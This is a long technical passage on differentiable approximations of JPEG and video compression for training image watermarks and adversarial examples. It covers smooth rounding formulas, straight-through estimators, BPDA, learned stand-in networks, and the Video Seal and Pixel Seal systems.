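HiDDeN, a watermarking system that Zhu and colleagues published in 2018, simulates JPEG by setting high-frequency coefficients to zero rather than by imitating the rounding function. It does this either with a mask or by dropping coefficients at random. As with a mask over pixels, the gradient passes only through the coefficients that remain.

HiDDeN's JPEG simulation trains the embedder to put its message in low frequencies, which JPEG mostly preserves, but it doesn't round the coefficients it keeps. If the embedder changes a coefficient from 0 to 5 and the quantization table entry is 16, the change survives the simulation, while real JPEG rounds 5/16 to 0. The embedder can therefore learn which frequencies to use without learning how strong the signal has to be.

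Reich (2023) compares JPEG replacements extensively in his master's thesis, *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*. He left random dropping out of his experiments because its gradients are sparse and it offers no control over the quality factor.

### When the simulated image differs from the real one

Any smooth replacement produces a somewhat different image from real JPEG, and the networks before and after it can learn to use the difference. For example, an embedder could write one bit by setting the coefficient above to either 12 or −12. The sine replacement turns these into 2.9 and −2.9, which the extractor can easily learn to tell apart. Real JPEG turns both into 0, so the extractor could only guess the bit in a published picture. The cubic gives 0.48 and −0.48, which are closer together, but a sensitive enough extractor could still distinguish them. The training loss does not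 penalise this strategy, which is one reason some training programs mix simulated compression with real compression.

Partial rounding also distorts the image less than real rounding. If the fractional parts of the scaled coefficients are evenly spread, the cubic causes about 73% of the mean squared distortion of real rounding, and the sine only 15%. A generator may therefore be training against much milder compression than real JPEG applies at the same quality factor.

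Two papers on photo forensics show how large this effect can be. *Content Authentication for Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2018) and *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) both replace a camera's image processing with a neural network, followed by simulated JPEG compression. In the second paper, simulated compression at quality 50 degraded images about as much as real compression at quality 80, judged by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of how closely two images match. Both papers report that their code matched the standard codec with ordinary rounding, so the discrepancy must come mostly from the smooth formula.

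The cubic has the smallest forward error of the three deterministic formulas. For evenly spread fractional parts, its root mean square deviation from real rounding is 0.047, compared with 0.069 for a ten-term Fourier series and 0.21 for the sine. The Fourier series would need more than 20 terms to match the cubic.

The cubic also had a lower average error than the Fourier series on real images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, found this at every quality factor on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the cubic to make adversarial images that survive uploading to Facebook, which compressed most of their test images at quality 92. Errors at high quality factors mattered most for their purpose, but WeChat most often used quality 58.

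### Missing details at low quality factors

A JPEG replacement with a good rounding formula still gives the wrong image if it leaves out other steps of the standard codec. Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) found in *Differentiable JPEG* that earlier replacements had concentrated on rounding the coefficients and omitted other steps, mostly in how the codec builds the quantization table.

JPEG software calculates a scale $s$ from the quality factor $q$. It then multiplies each standard table entry by $s/100$, converts the result to a whole number and limits it to the range 1 to 255:

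$$s(q) = \begin{cases}5000/q & q < 50\\ 200-2q & q \ge 50\end{cases}$$

At quality 1, $s$ is 5000, so JPEG scales a table entry of 16 to 800 and then caps it at 255. Shin and Song's replacement has no cap. For a coefficient of 300, real JPEG rounds 300/255 to 1 and returns 255, while the replacement divides by 800, applies the cubic, and returns about 42.

The omission makes little difference at moderate quality factors. On one example image at quality 50, Reich measured a PSNR against real JPEG of 43.13 decibels for Shin and Song's replacement and 43.25 for his own. At quality 1, the figures were 18.05 and 36.39, which means the squared error of Reich's replacement was about 68 times smaller.

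He then added the missing steps one at a time and averaged the results over 14 test images and quality factors from 1 to 10. Limiting the table entries raised PSNR from 31.07 to 35.10 decibels, and rounding them down raised it to 35.95. Rounding down the scale added almost nothing. Limiting the output pixels to the range 0 to 255 then raised PSNR to 38.28. An ordinary limit would stop the gradient for every value outside the range, so his version keeps a slope of 0.001 there.

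*Differentiable JPEG* reports gains over the best earlier method of 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 under strong compression. According to the tables in the thesis, these gains come from a variant that uses real rounding in the forward pass. The fully smooth version gained 2.58 and 6.65 decibels over the same method.

### When the gradient misleads

A close match in the forward pass does not guarantee a useful gradient. Reich tested the gradients by attacking a ResNet-50 classifier on 5,000 ImageNet images. Each attack took ten gradient steps through a JPEG replacement, changing no pixel by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. He then compressed the attacked images with real JPEG and measured the classifier's accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a stronger attack and therefore a more useful gradient.

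In one experiment, he kept the rest of his JPEG replacement fixed and changed only the rounding formula. The linear formula in this comparison is $\mathrm{round}(x) + 0.1\,(x-\mathrm{round}(x))$, which has a slope of 0.1 everywhere except at its jumps:

| Formula | PSNR against real JPEG, quality 1–99 | Accuracy after attack, quality 1–99 | Accuracy after attack, quality 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 66.83% | 33.36% |
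| Fourier series, 10 terms | 41.28 | 39.53% | 20.16% |
| Linear | 42.37 | 25.69% | 22.41% |
| Tanh | 38.51 | 22.52% | 15.20% |
| Sigmoid | 42.29 | 20.28% | 6.34% |
| Cubic | 42.60 | 14.39% | 7.97% |

The Fourier series came within 1.4 decibels of the cubic in the forward pass, but its attack left the classifier with almost three times the accuracy that the cubic's did. Reich attributes this to the series' wavy shape, which would matter because, as the worked coefficient shows, a small change in a coefficient can reverse the sign of its gradient. The tanh formula had the worst forward match, yet its attack was much stronger than the Fourier attack.

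The linear formula and the cubic have nearly the same forward error but different slopes. The linear formula gives every coefficient the same slope, so the attack treats all coefficients as equally easy to change. The factor of 0.1 has no effect because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. The cubic gives more weight to coefficients near a rounding threshold, where a small perturbation can change the stored integer. This probably explains much of the cubic's advantage, since the attack can make only small perturbations.

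Improving the forward pass had much less effect on the attacks. Reich's complete replacement and Shin and Song's both use the cubic approximation to rounding. At quality factors from 1 to 10, Reich's matched real JPEG 7.2 decibels better, but accuracy after the attack fell only from 8.98% with Shin and Song's to 7.97% with Reich's. Over the whole quality range, it fell from 15.11% to 14.39%.

These experiments are good evidence that the cubic's gradient is useful, but they probably understate how much the forward error matters for watermarking. The attack changes one image in ten steps against a fixed classifier, whereas an embedder and an extractor train together for many thousands of steps and have far more opportunity to converge on a signal that survives only in the simulation.

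### Soft quantizers and learned compression settings

More recent work uses a soft quantizer, which takes a weighted average of all the values that the decoder could return. Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, define it for a coefficient $z$ and table entry $q$ as

$$Q_d(z) = \sum_i iq\,\frac{e^{-\alpha(z-iq)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha(z-jq)^2}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the allowed integers. The nearest value gets the largest weight, and as $\alpha$ grows the result approaches ordinary rounding. The derivative with respect to $z$ is $2\alpha$ times the variance of the weighted values, so it is never negative and the function has none of the reversals of the Fourier series. For the coefficient of 12 with table entry 60, setting $\alpha q^2 = 5$ gives a decoded value of 2.8 and a derivative of 0.46, which is similar to the sine. Setting $\alpha q^2 = 10$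 gives 0.15 and 0.05, so it is closer to real rounding but passes on much less gradient.

Salamah and colleagues put this layer in front of a classifier and trained the table entries together with the classifier's weights. The layer adds only 128 trainable numbers, and it increased accuracy by up to 20.9% on datasets of visually similar categories. It stays in the model after training, so there is no mismatch between simulated and real compression. The random-transformation defence that Sitawarin and colleagues studied has the same advantage, because they replaced the non-differentiable transformations with smooth versions in the defence itself. A watermark designer can't do this, because the platform that receives the picture decides how to compress it.

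Other systems train through a smooth version of JPEG but produce ordinary JPEG files. *Learning to Improve Image Compression without Changing the Standard Decoder* (2020) places a network before the encoder that adjusts the strength of each frequency in the image. The paper uses the cubic approximation of rounding to train this network and to learn the quantization tables.

Learning the compression settings requires useful derivatives with respect to the quality factor or the quantization table, as well as the image. Reich tested the quality derivative by comparing simulated and real JPEG at the same quality factor, where the two should match and the gradient of their difference with respect to quality should be close to zero. This gradient averaged 0.587 for Shin and Song's replacement and 0.022 for Reich's own.

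*Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) also learns JPEG settings for neural networks, using soft quantizers. It attributes the unsatisfactory performance of earlier trainable versions of JPEG to their rough approximations, but notes that these versions generally outperformed methods based on heuristics or sensitivity analysis.

The cubic replacement for rounding is still available in standard software. *Codec*, a documentation page for the open-source image library Kornia, describes a differentiable JPEG function based on work by Shin and Song and by Reich and colleagues. Its gradients reach the image, the quality factor and the quantization tables. The function expects pixel values from 0 to 1, so any normalisation applied for a neural network has to be undone first. Otherwise the rounding steps will be the wrong size relative to the image.

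## Straight-through estimators: the real transformation forward, a substitute derivative backward

A smooth replacement for JPEG gives the downstream network a different image than real JPEG would, so a generator can learn a signal that survives the simulated compression but not the real one. A straight-through estimator avoids this by running the real transformation in the forward pass and replacing only its derivative in the backward pass. The usual substitute is the derivative of the identity function, so the gradient passes back as if the transformation had left the image unchanged.

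According to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), the need for differentiable operations, rather than any property of the network, limits which distortions can be used in watermark training. A straight-through estimator widens the choice considerably, because the transformation can be any program that returns an image of the same size, including a video codec. However, the identity's derivative contains no information about what the program removed, and for some transformations it is wrong.

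### From binary neurons to watermarks

The method comes from research on neurons that are either on or off. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) studied neurons that output 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$ and 0 otherwise, where $a$ is the neuron's input and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The output jumps between two values, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They compared four remedies, one of which copies the gradient at the neuron's output to its input. They named this one the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

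The estimator is biased, so its average over many random draws differs from the true gradient. Bengio and colleagues noted that it has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons, but not necessarily for several layers. They also derived an unbiased estimator, $(h-\sigma(a))L$, where $h$ is the neuron's output and $L$ the loss. *MuProp* (2015) describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance, and reports that its own unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks.

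*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) traces the straight-through estimator to the perceptron of the 1950s, whose learning rule treats a threshold as if it were the identity. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version of the estimator, which gives the non-differentiable function a constant derivative of about 1, from a version derived for random binary neurons. Watermarking uses the crude version.

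Chaoning Zhang and colleagues applied it to watermarking in 2021 under the name "forward attack simulation layer". Their layer treats the change a distortion makes as noise and adds it to the marked image. *Deep Boosting Robustness of DNN-based Image Watermarking via DBMark* (2022) uses the layer for non-differentiable distortions such as JPEG, and ordinary gradients for all others. *SepMark* (2023) computes the same kind of difference for a distortion chosen at random from a pool of common and malicious ones.

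### The implementation, line by line

The whole method fits into one formula:

$$\tilde u = u + \mathrm{stopgradient}\left(T(u)-u\right)$$

In PyTorch, it takes four lines:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    v = T(u)
gap = v - u.detach()
out = u + gap
```

The first line stops PyTorch from recording the operations inside the block. The second runs the transformation, which may write a file, call an external encoder and read the result back. The third subtracts the original image from the transformed one. `detach` returns a version of $u$ that PyTorch treats as a constant, so no gradient passes through `gap`. The last line adds `gap` to the original image.

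In the forward pass, the two copies of $u$ cancel, so `out` equals $T(u)$ up to floating-point error. In the backward pass, only the first term of the last line depends on $u$, and its derivative is 1, so the gradient at `out` passes to $u$ unchanged.

In the toy example with $u = 3w$ and a loss of $(v-5)^2$, rounding left $w$ stuck at 1.1 with a gradient of zero. The straight-through gradient at that point is −4 × 1 × 3 = −12. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent moves $w$ to 1.22, where $u = 3.66$ rounds to 4 and the loss falls from 4 to 1. Five more steps, each of 0.06, bring $w$ to 1.52, where $u$ rounds to 5 and both the loss and the gradient are zero. The first four of these steps leave the loss at 1, but they bring $u$ close enough to 4.5 for the fifth to cross it.

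### Backward pass differentiable approximation

The identity is one possible substitute among many. Athalye and colleagues generalised the method as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which they developed to attack classifiers protected by non-differentiable preprocessing. BPDA takes any differentiable function $g$ that is similar to $T$ and uses only its derivative:

$$\nabla_u L \approx J_g(u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L\,\Big|_{v=T(u)}$$

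Setting $g(u) = u$ gives the straight-through estimator. A smooth replacement multiplies by the same Jacobian, $J_g(u)$, but evaluates the downstream gradient at $v = g(u)$, an image the downstream network never receives in use.

This difference can determine whether an attack works. Athalye and colleagues found that using $g$ in both passes was completely ineffective against a defence by Song and colleagues, and many times less effective than BPDA against one by Buckman and colleagues. A network's gradient can differ greatly between two similar images, so the gradient at the approximate image may be little use at the real one. BPDA's drawback is that each step is slightly wrong and the attack often needs more of them.

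The gap depends on the transformation and on how well $g$ matches it. Reich's attacks used the cubic formula in both the forward and backward passes and still worked well against real JPEG, which the formula closely matches.

For watermarking, BPDA has a further advantage over smooth replacements, because training can't reward a signal that real compression would erase. If both passes use the sine formula, an extractor can learn to distinguish coefficients that real JPEG would round to the same value. BPDA rounds them in the forward pass, so the extractor receives identical values, and the embedder still receives the sine's derivative in the backward pass.

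### Why the identity ignores JPEG's quantisation table

A programmer can substitute the identity's derivative for that of JPEG's rounding step alone, inside a differentiable version of the codec, or for that of the entire codec. Both options give the same gradient, apart from the effects of chroma subsampling and clipping, even though the first keeps the exact derivatives of all the other steps. The following derivation is original to this report.

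Let the invertible matrix $A$ combine the colour conversion and the cosine transform for every block, and let the diagonal matrix $Q$ contain the quantisation table entries. Without subsampling and clipping, the codec is

$$v = A^{-1}Q\,\mathrm{round}\left(Q^{-1}(Au+c)\right)+d$$

where the constants $c$ and $d$ come from the level shift and the offsets in the colour conversion. Let $R$ be the diagonal matrix of the derivatives assigned to the rounding step, one per coefficient. The chain rule gives

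$$J = A^{-1}\,Q\,R\,Q^{-1}A = A^{-1}R\,A$$

because diagonal matrices can change places, so that $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel. The straight-through estimator sets every entry of $R$ to 1, and then $J = A^{-1}A = I$.

The backward pass no longer depends on the quantisation table. For a given downstream gradient, it is the same at quality factor 10 as at quality factor 95, and it treats a frequency that JPEG always erases like one that JPEG preserves. With the cubic formula, by contrast, the entries of $R$ are close to 0 for coefficients that are small compared with their table entries, so $A^{-1}RA$ filters those frequencies out of the gradient.

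Differentiating subsampling and clipping exactly preserves a little information. Colour subsampling averages the colour gradient over 2-by-2 pixel squares, so it removes the finest colour detail from the gradient as well as from the image. Clipping sets the gradient to zero for values outside the allowed range. Both effects disappear when the backward pass treats the whole codec as the identity.

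Rewriting JPEG in a deep learning framework therefore brings almost no benefit to anyone using the identity. MetaCloak-JPEG, which applies the estimator to the rounding step, would get nearly the same gradient from an ordinary JPEG program inside the four lines above.

### Trained extractors and fixed models

Only the forward pass contains information about which frequencies survive compression, because it gives the downstream network an image that has actually been compressed. Whether that information reaches the generator depends on whether the downstream network can learn.

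Suppose an embedder can write a bit into two coefficients, both equal to 3. The table entry is 16 for the low-frequency coefficient and 100 for the high-frequency one, so real JPEG decodes both as 0. To survive quantization, the first must rise above 8 and the second above 50. If the extractor computes a score $w_1v_1 + w_2v_2$ from the decoded values $v_1$ and $v_2$, starting with small random weights, the straight-through gradient at each coefficient is proportional to the extractor's weight for it.

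Once the first coefficient passes 8, it decodes as 16, and the extractor can start learning to read it. Its weight $w_1$ grows, and so does the gradient that the embedder receives for this coefficient. The second coefficient still decodes as 0, so the gradient for $w_2$, which is proportional to $v_2$, is also 0. That weight stays at its small starting value, or shrinks if training uses weight decay. The embedder's gradient therefore becomes larger for the frequency that survives, even though the derivative used for JPEG in the backward pass is the same for both.

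A fixed downstream model cannot adapt in this way. If a classifier or diffusion model is sensitive to high frequencies, its gradients for them are large no matter how much of them the compression erases. PGD then uses part of its limited perturbation on changes that the compression will remove. With a limit of 8 per pixel on a 0 to 255 scale, a perturbation can move a block's highest-frequency coefficient by at most about 53, and only if the entire block is devoted to that frequency. Crossing a threshold at 50 is therefore almost impossible in practice, but the straight-through gradient keeps pushing the perturbation towards it.

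Reich's comparison of rounding formulas gives a rough idea of how much using the identity's derivative weakens an attack. By the derivation above, the Jacobian of his linear formula is a constant multiple of the identity, again ignoring subsampling and clipping, so comparing it with the cubic formula comes close to testing the identity's derivative in attacks on a fixed classifier. The attack using the linear formula left the classifier with 2.8 times the accuracy that the cubic's did at quality factors from 1 to 10, and 1.8 times over the whole quality range.

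The cubic works less well while an embedder's signal is still weak, because it gives the embedder almost no gradient. The identity lets small changes accumulate until they cross a threshold, as in the example with $w$, so it suits a generator that trains for many thousands of steps alongside an extractor.

### Crops, rotations and other transformations that move pixels

Athalye and colleagues justify the identity by the condition $T(u) \approx u$. Compression satisfies this condition because each output pixel has nearly the same colour as the input pixel at the same position. Rotation does not satisfy it because the colours at most positions change, although a person may still find the rotated photograph similar to the original.

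After a quarter turn, the top left corner of the output contains content from another corner. The correct backward pass returns the gradient to that original corner, but the straight-through estimator leaves it at the top left, where the embedder changes pixels that had no influence on that part of the extractor's input. If a crop changes the size of the image, the subtraction $T(u)-u$ is undefined. If the program then enlarges the crop to the original size, the formula runs without an error but puts most of the gradient in the wrong place.

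Even a small shift can make the straight-through gradient point the wrong way. Suppose the transformation moves the image sideways by $s$ pixels and the gradient is a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel. The correlation between the correct gradient and the straight-through gradient is then $\cos(2\pi fs)$. For a shift of one pixel and a wave 16 pixels long, the correlation is 0.92, so the mismatch hardly matters. For a wave two pixels long, it is −1, and every step increases the extractor's error. This is a practical problem because watermarks often consist of fine patterns.

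Crops and rotations don't need a substitute derivative, because bilinear sampling gives exact derivatives for them. A program that crops an image and then compresses it can use the exact derivative for the crop and the identity as the substitute derivative for the codec, and the chain rule combines the two.

### When a biased gradient still reduces the loss

A straight-through gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual guarantee that a small enough step reduces the loss doesn't apply. Yin and colleagues proved when it still does, in a simplified setting. Their network has the form

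$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\mathbf{1}\{Z_i^{\top}w>0\}$$

where the rows $Z_i$ of the input contain independent Gaussian numbers, $w$ and $v$ are trainable weights, and each unit outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. The network learns to imitate another network of the same form with fixed weights $w^*$ and $v^*$. Yin and colleagues compared three substitutes for the derivative of the threshold: the derivatives of the identity, of the ReLU function $\max(x,0)$, and of a clipped ReLU that stops rising at 1.

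With either ReLU, the average straight-through gradient correlates positively with the true gradient of the average loss. If the learning rate is small enough, the supply of data is unlimited and $w$ stays away from zero, the loss then falls at every step and training converges to a saddle point or a local minimum. With the identity, the guarantee fails near certain local minima, where $w$ points exactly opposite to $w^*$. The substitute gradient may not be zero there, in which case training doesn't settle.

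Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed similar behaviour in larger networks. Training with the identity or the plain ReLU could become unstable at a good minimum and move to a worse one, with a much higher training loss and lower accuracy. The clipped ReLU worked best for the deeper networks. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the way it matches the quantised activation at both extremes, where that activation is flat.

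More recent results for other networks also show the identity's limits. *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) extends the analysis to activations with several levels and to classes that are not linearly separable, and argues that a working substitute should rise where the real function rises. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stalled below about 93% when the hidden layer used the identity. It exceeded 98% when the hidden layer used a different estimator and the output layer used a straight-through estimator.

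The failure that Yin and colleagues proved probably matters less for JPEG. Their threshold function has only two values, so the gap between it and the identity grows without limit as the input grows, whereas rounding never differs from the identity by more than 0.5. The image-processing step most like their case is the clamp to the range 0 to 255, which has a usable derivative of its own.

A different argument explains why the identity suits some frequencies better than others. Add uniform noise $n$ between −0.5 and 0.5 to a number before rounding it. The average result is exactly the original number:

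$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{round}(x+n)\right] = x$$

A derivative of 1 is therefore exact for the average output. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* describes the same relationship for on-off neurons, where a suitable substitute derivative approximates the true gradient of a noisy network.

Variation between photographs can have the same effect as the noise. A low-frequency coefficient with a table entry of 16 may vary by hundreds from block to block, so its position between two rounding thresholds is almost random. Adding 1 to it in every block raises the decoded value by about 1 on average. A high-frequency coefficient with an entry of 100 nearly always lies between −50 and 50, so adding 1 to it usually has no effect. The identity's derivative of 1 is therefore about right on average for frequencies that JPEG keeps, and much too large for those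 it erases.

An excessive derivative at some frequencies doesn't by itself turn the gradient around. Let $\hat g_k$ be the downstream gradient for coefficient $k$ of a black-and-white image, and $r_k$ the slope that BPDA assigns to its rounding. The cosine transform preserves angles, so the inner product of the straight-through gradient and the BPDA gradient is

$$\sum_k r_k\,\hat g_k^2$$

This is never negative for an increasing function such as the cubic, so the two gradients are at most 90 degrees apart. This bound applies to the pixels, not to a generator's weights, because multiplying both gradients by the generator's Jacobian can change the angle between them. Whether the identity works for weights mostly has to be tested by experiment.

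### Video Seal: training past H.264

Video codecs have no backward implementation in PyTorch, so Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024) used the straight-through estimator to train a video watermark in *Video Seal*. They chose it over a differentiable approximation because it is easy to implement and already popular. An earlier system, ItoV, had used the same method to train on video compression.

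Video Seal writes 96 bits into frames of 256 by 256 pixels. A network with 16 million weights embeds the message, and one with 24 million extracts it. For longer and larger videos, the system computes the watermark for every fourth frame, enlarges it to the original resolution and copies it to the next three frames.

During training, the program randomly crops, rotates, recolours or compresses the marked frames. It compresses them with ordinary software, Pillow for JPEG and FFmpeg for video. For H.264, training used constant rate factor (CRF) values from 9 to 27, where a higher number means coarser compression.

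Training has three stages:

| Stage | Data | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Image pre-training, 800 epochs | 500,000 photographs | Embedder and extractor |
| Mixed training, the first 250 of 300 epochs | Photographs and clips of 32 frames | Embedder and extractor |
| Fine-tuning, the remaining epochs | Photographs and clips | Extractor only |

Only the first two stages need a gradient that crosses the compression, because the embedder is fixed in the last.

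The training program also rescales the gradient of each loss by its norm at the embedder's last layer. This matters because a straight-through estimator can return a gradient that is much too large for frequencies the codec removes. The rescaling corrects the overall size of the gradient but not its direction.

Fernandez and colleagues tested whether video compression helps in training, using smaller models with 16-bit messages. They compared training on images only, on videos only, and on images followed by a mixture of both, and they tried each setup that included video with and without compression. Image pre-training followed by mixed training with compression worked best. Accuracy rose quickly once training included videos, especially under strong compression (CRF 40 and 50), and image quality didn't suffer. Training on videos alone gave very low accuracy. They published these comparisons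 as curves, without exact accuracies.

The experiment shows that compressed videos are useful training data, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the straight-through gradient, because adding compression changes both the extractor's training images and the embedder's gradient. A third version that applies compression in the forward pass and blocks the gradient in the backward pass would separate the two effects.

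Another of their experiments suggests that the extractor contributes a lot. They trained models with 64 and 128 bits for 1,000 epochs, then froze the embedder and trained the extractor for 200 more. Leaving compression out until the embedder was frozen made no significant difference, although they judged that including it from the start was slightly better. By training on other distortions, an embedder can apparently learn to produce a signal that survives compression fairly well, and the extractor can then adapt to the codec.

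The finished model's results on H.264 support the same conclusion. The comparison includes five image watermarks (MBRS, HiDDeN, TrustMark, CIN and WAM), all applied to videos with the same frame-copying method. The combined test uses CRF 30, a crop to half the area and a reduction in brightness. Random guessing would give a bit accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Bits | CRF 30 | CRF 40 | CRF 50 | Combined |
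|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 96 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| TrustMark | 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| MBRS | 256 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CIN | 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| WAM | 32 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HiDDeN | 48 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Against H.264 alone, Video Seal is not clearly better than image watermarks. TrustMark, with almost the same message length, is more accurate than Video Seal at CRF 30 and 40 but less accurate at CRF 50. CIN is more accurate throughout, but its message is less than a third as long. All of these tests use stronger compression than Video Seal was trained on.

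Video Seal's large advantage is in the combined test. MBRS and CIN were not trained on distortions that move pixels, and their accuracy falls to chance after the crop. Much of Video Seal's lead therefore probably comes from training on crops and rotations, which have exact gradients, rather than from the substitute gradient for the codec.

### Pixel Seal: the same estimator with a different training schedule

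A year later, *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) kept the straight-through formula for JPEG and other non-differentiable transformations but changed most of the rest of the training. Its model embeds 256 bits.

The largest change is to the losses. Earlier systems penalise the difference between the marked and original images with formulas such as mean squared error, which penalises a faint blob in a clear sky no more than the same change in grass. Pixel Seal uses only the extraction loss and a discriminator that learns to recognise marked images. The paper calls this "adversarial-only" training, in the GAN sense. A fixed formula also weakens the watermark in smooth areas, where people would notice it.

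Training starts with a strong, visible watermark and only the extraction loss. Once the extractor reads the message reliably, training adds the discriminator and gradually reduces the watermark's strength from 1.0 to 0.2. A final stage fine-tunes the model at that strength. When Souček and colleagues either used a strength of 0.2 or included the discriminator from the beginning, bit accuracy stayed at 50%.

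The need to start training with a strong watermark fits with how a straight-through estimator works. If compression erases a faint watermark, the extractor has nothing to learn from, and the gradient it returns depends on its random starting weights. A strong watermark survives compression, so the extractor can learn which parts of the signal to read before the embedder has to make them faint. But training also applied many other distortions, and no experiment tested whether compression caused the failure.

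Pixel Seal also applies its distortions and its discriminator at higher resolutions, up to 768 by 768 pixels, and simulates the resizing that happens in use. Compared with training at a fixed 256 by 256, this raised bit accuracy on photographs from 0.96 to 0.99 under compression, and from 0.68 to 0.94 under combined cropping, compression and darkening.

The model trains only on photographs. For videos, it averages some of the embedder's internal features over groups of four neighbouring frames, which makes embedding faster and needs no further training. Souček and colleagues compared it with the original Video Seal and with version 1.0, a later model that also writes 256 bits. Bit accuracy on two sets of videos was:

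| Model | Compression, generated videos | Compression, real videos | Combined, generated videos | Combined, real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Video Seal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Pixel Seal | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Pixel Seal was not trained on any videos, yet it comes within three percentage points of Video Seal 1.0 under video compression and outperforms it when the video is also cropped and darkened. Training on video clips therefore seems less important than the original *Video Seal* experiments suggested, although the models differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion. Souček and colleagues tested their losses, schedule and resolution separately, but did not compare the straight-through estimator with other ways of getting a gradient past compression.

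## Networks and queries that stand in for a missing derivative

A straight-through gradient contains no information about which details a codec removes. A training program can get that information by running the transformation many times and recording how the output changes with the input. It can train a neural network to imitate the transformation and then differentiate the network, or it can estimate the gradient directly at each training step by changing the image slightly and measuring how the loss changes.

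### Fitting a network to input-output pairs

To build a learned stand-in, a program runs the real transformation $T$ on a large set of images and saves each input $u$ with its output $T(u)$. It then trains a network $P_\psi$ with weights $\psi$ to predict the outputs, for example by minimising the squared error:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_u\left[\,\lVert P_\psi(u)-T(u)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Finally, it freezes $\psi$ and puts the network between the generator and the downstream model, so backpropagation uses the network's Jacobian in place of $J_T$.

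Freezing $P_\psi$ prevents gradient descent from lowering the loss by turning it into a gentler transformation. Once the pairs exist, training no longer needs $T$, so $T$ can be a closed program, a chip, a diffusion edit too long to backpropagate through, or a physical process. Training can also use the real $T$ in the forward pass and $P_\psi$ only for the derivative, as in BPDA, but then $T$ has to run at every step.

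### A small output error with a large derivative error

The fitting loss compares outputs and places no direct constraint on the Jacobian. Suppose $T$ darkens a pixel by a fifth, so that $T(u) = 0.8u$ on a scale of 0 to 255, and the fitted network computes

$$P(u) = 0.8u + 0.5\sin(4u)$$

The approximation's output is never off by more than half a grey level, which is too small to notice. But its derivative is $0.8 + 2\cos(4u)$, which ranges from −1.2 to 2.8 when it should be 0.8 everywhere. The derivative is negative for about 37% of pixel values, so a gradient step there moves the pixel the wrong way.

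An output error of at most $e$ does guarantee that the average slope over an interval of length $\ell$ is within $2e/\ell$ of the correct value. In this example, the error in the average slope over 10 grey levels is at most 0.1. The network therefore predicts the effect of large changes well, but backpropagation uses the slope at a single point.

A network that imitated a codec perfectly would be useless as a source of gradients, because it would also reproduce the zero derivative of rounding. Learned stand-ins can still work because a network of limited size smooths over the jumps. The generator should be trained on the codec's average response to changes about as large as those it can make, and training the stand-in to match the codec's outputs captures that response only indirectly.

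### A camera's image processor

Attacks on the chip that converts a camera sensor's raw measurements into a colour picture face this problem, because such chips are proprietary and provide no derivatives. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) imitated two of them, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*. Their stand-in interpolates the missing colours and then applies a U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several image scales. They trained it on raw captures paired with the chip's pictures, then ran PGD on the raw image, taking gradients through the stand-in and a classifier.

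The stand-in's pictures looked like the chip's, but in many cases the attacks had a low success rate on the real chip. The problem was worst when the attack had to fool one camera and leave others with the same classifier unaffected. That attack minimises

$$L(f(x+\delta),\,t) + \sum_i L(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x))$$

where $f$ is the target camera's processor followed by the classifier, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and each $f_i$ is another camera's processor followed by the same classifier. The perturbation has to exploit differences between processors that do nearly the same job, so even a modest error in the Jacobians can probably hide them.

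Phan and colleagues solved this by refitting the network near the images they wanted to attack. For each image, they used PGD through the network to make several perturbed versions, ran those through the real chip, and continued training the network on the resulting input-output pairs. Training on nearby inputs constrains the network's slope between them, and ordinary photographs are rarely close enough together to do this. The refitted network's output images looked much the same as before, but attacks using its gradients had consistently higher success rates.

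With the refitted stand-ins, camera-specific attacks produced the chosen label for 92.2% of images on the Myriad 2 and 93.8% on the Mali C71. Perturbations made for either chip caused errors on the other less than 5% of the time, compared with about 30% without the extra loss terms.

Refitting the stand-in suits an attacker with a fixed set of images. A generator's outputs change as it trains, so its designer might have to refit the stand-in repeatedly. Random transformations are even harder to imitate, and learned stand-ins failed against the random-transformation defence that Sitawarin and colleagues studied.

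### From a screen to a camera

Some transformations can't run inside a training loop. Wengrowski and Dana (2019), in *Light Field Messaging with Deep Photographic Steganography*, hid 1,024-bit messages in images that are shown on a screen and then photographed. They trained the embedder on 123,287 images for three epochs. A straight-through estimator would have needed a new photograph of every marked image in every epoch, about 370,000 in total.

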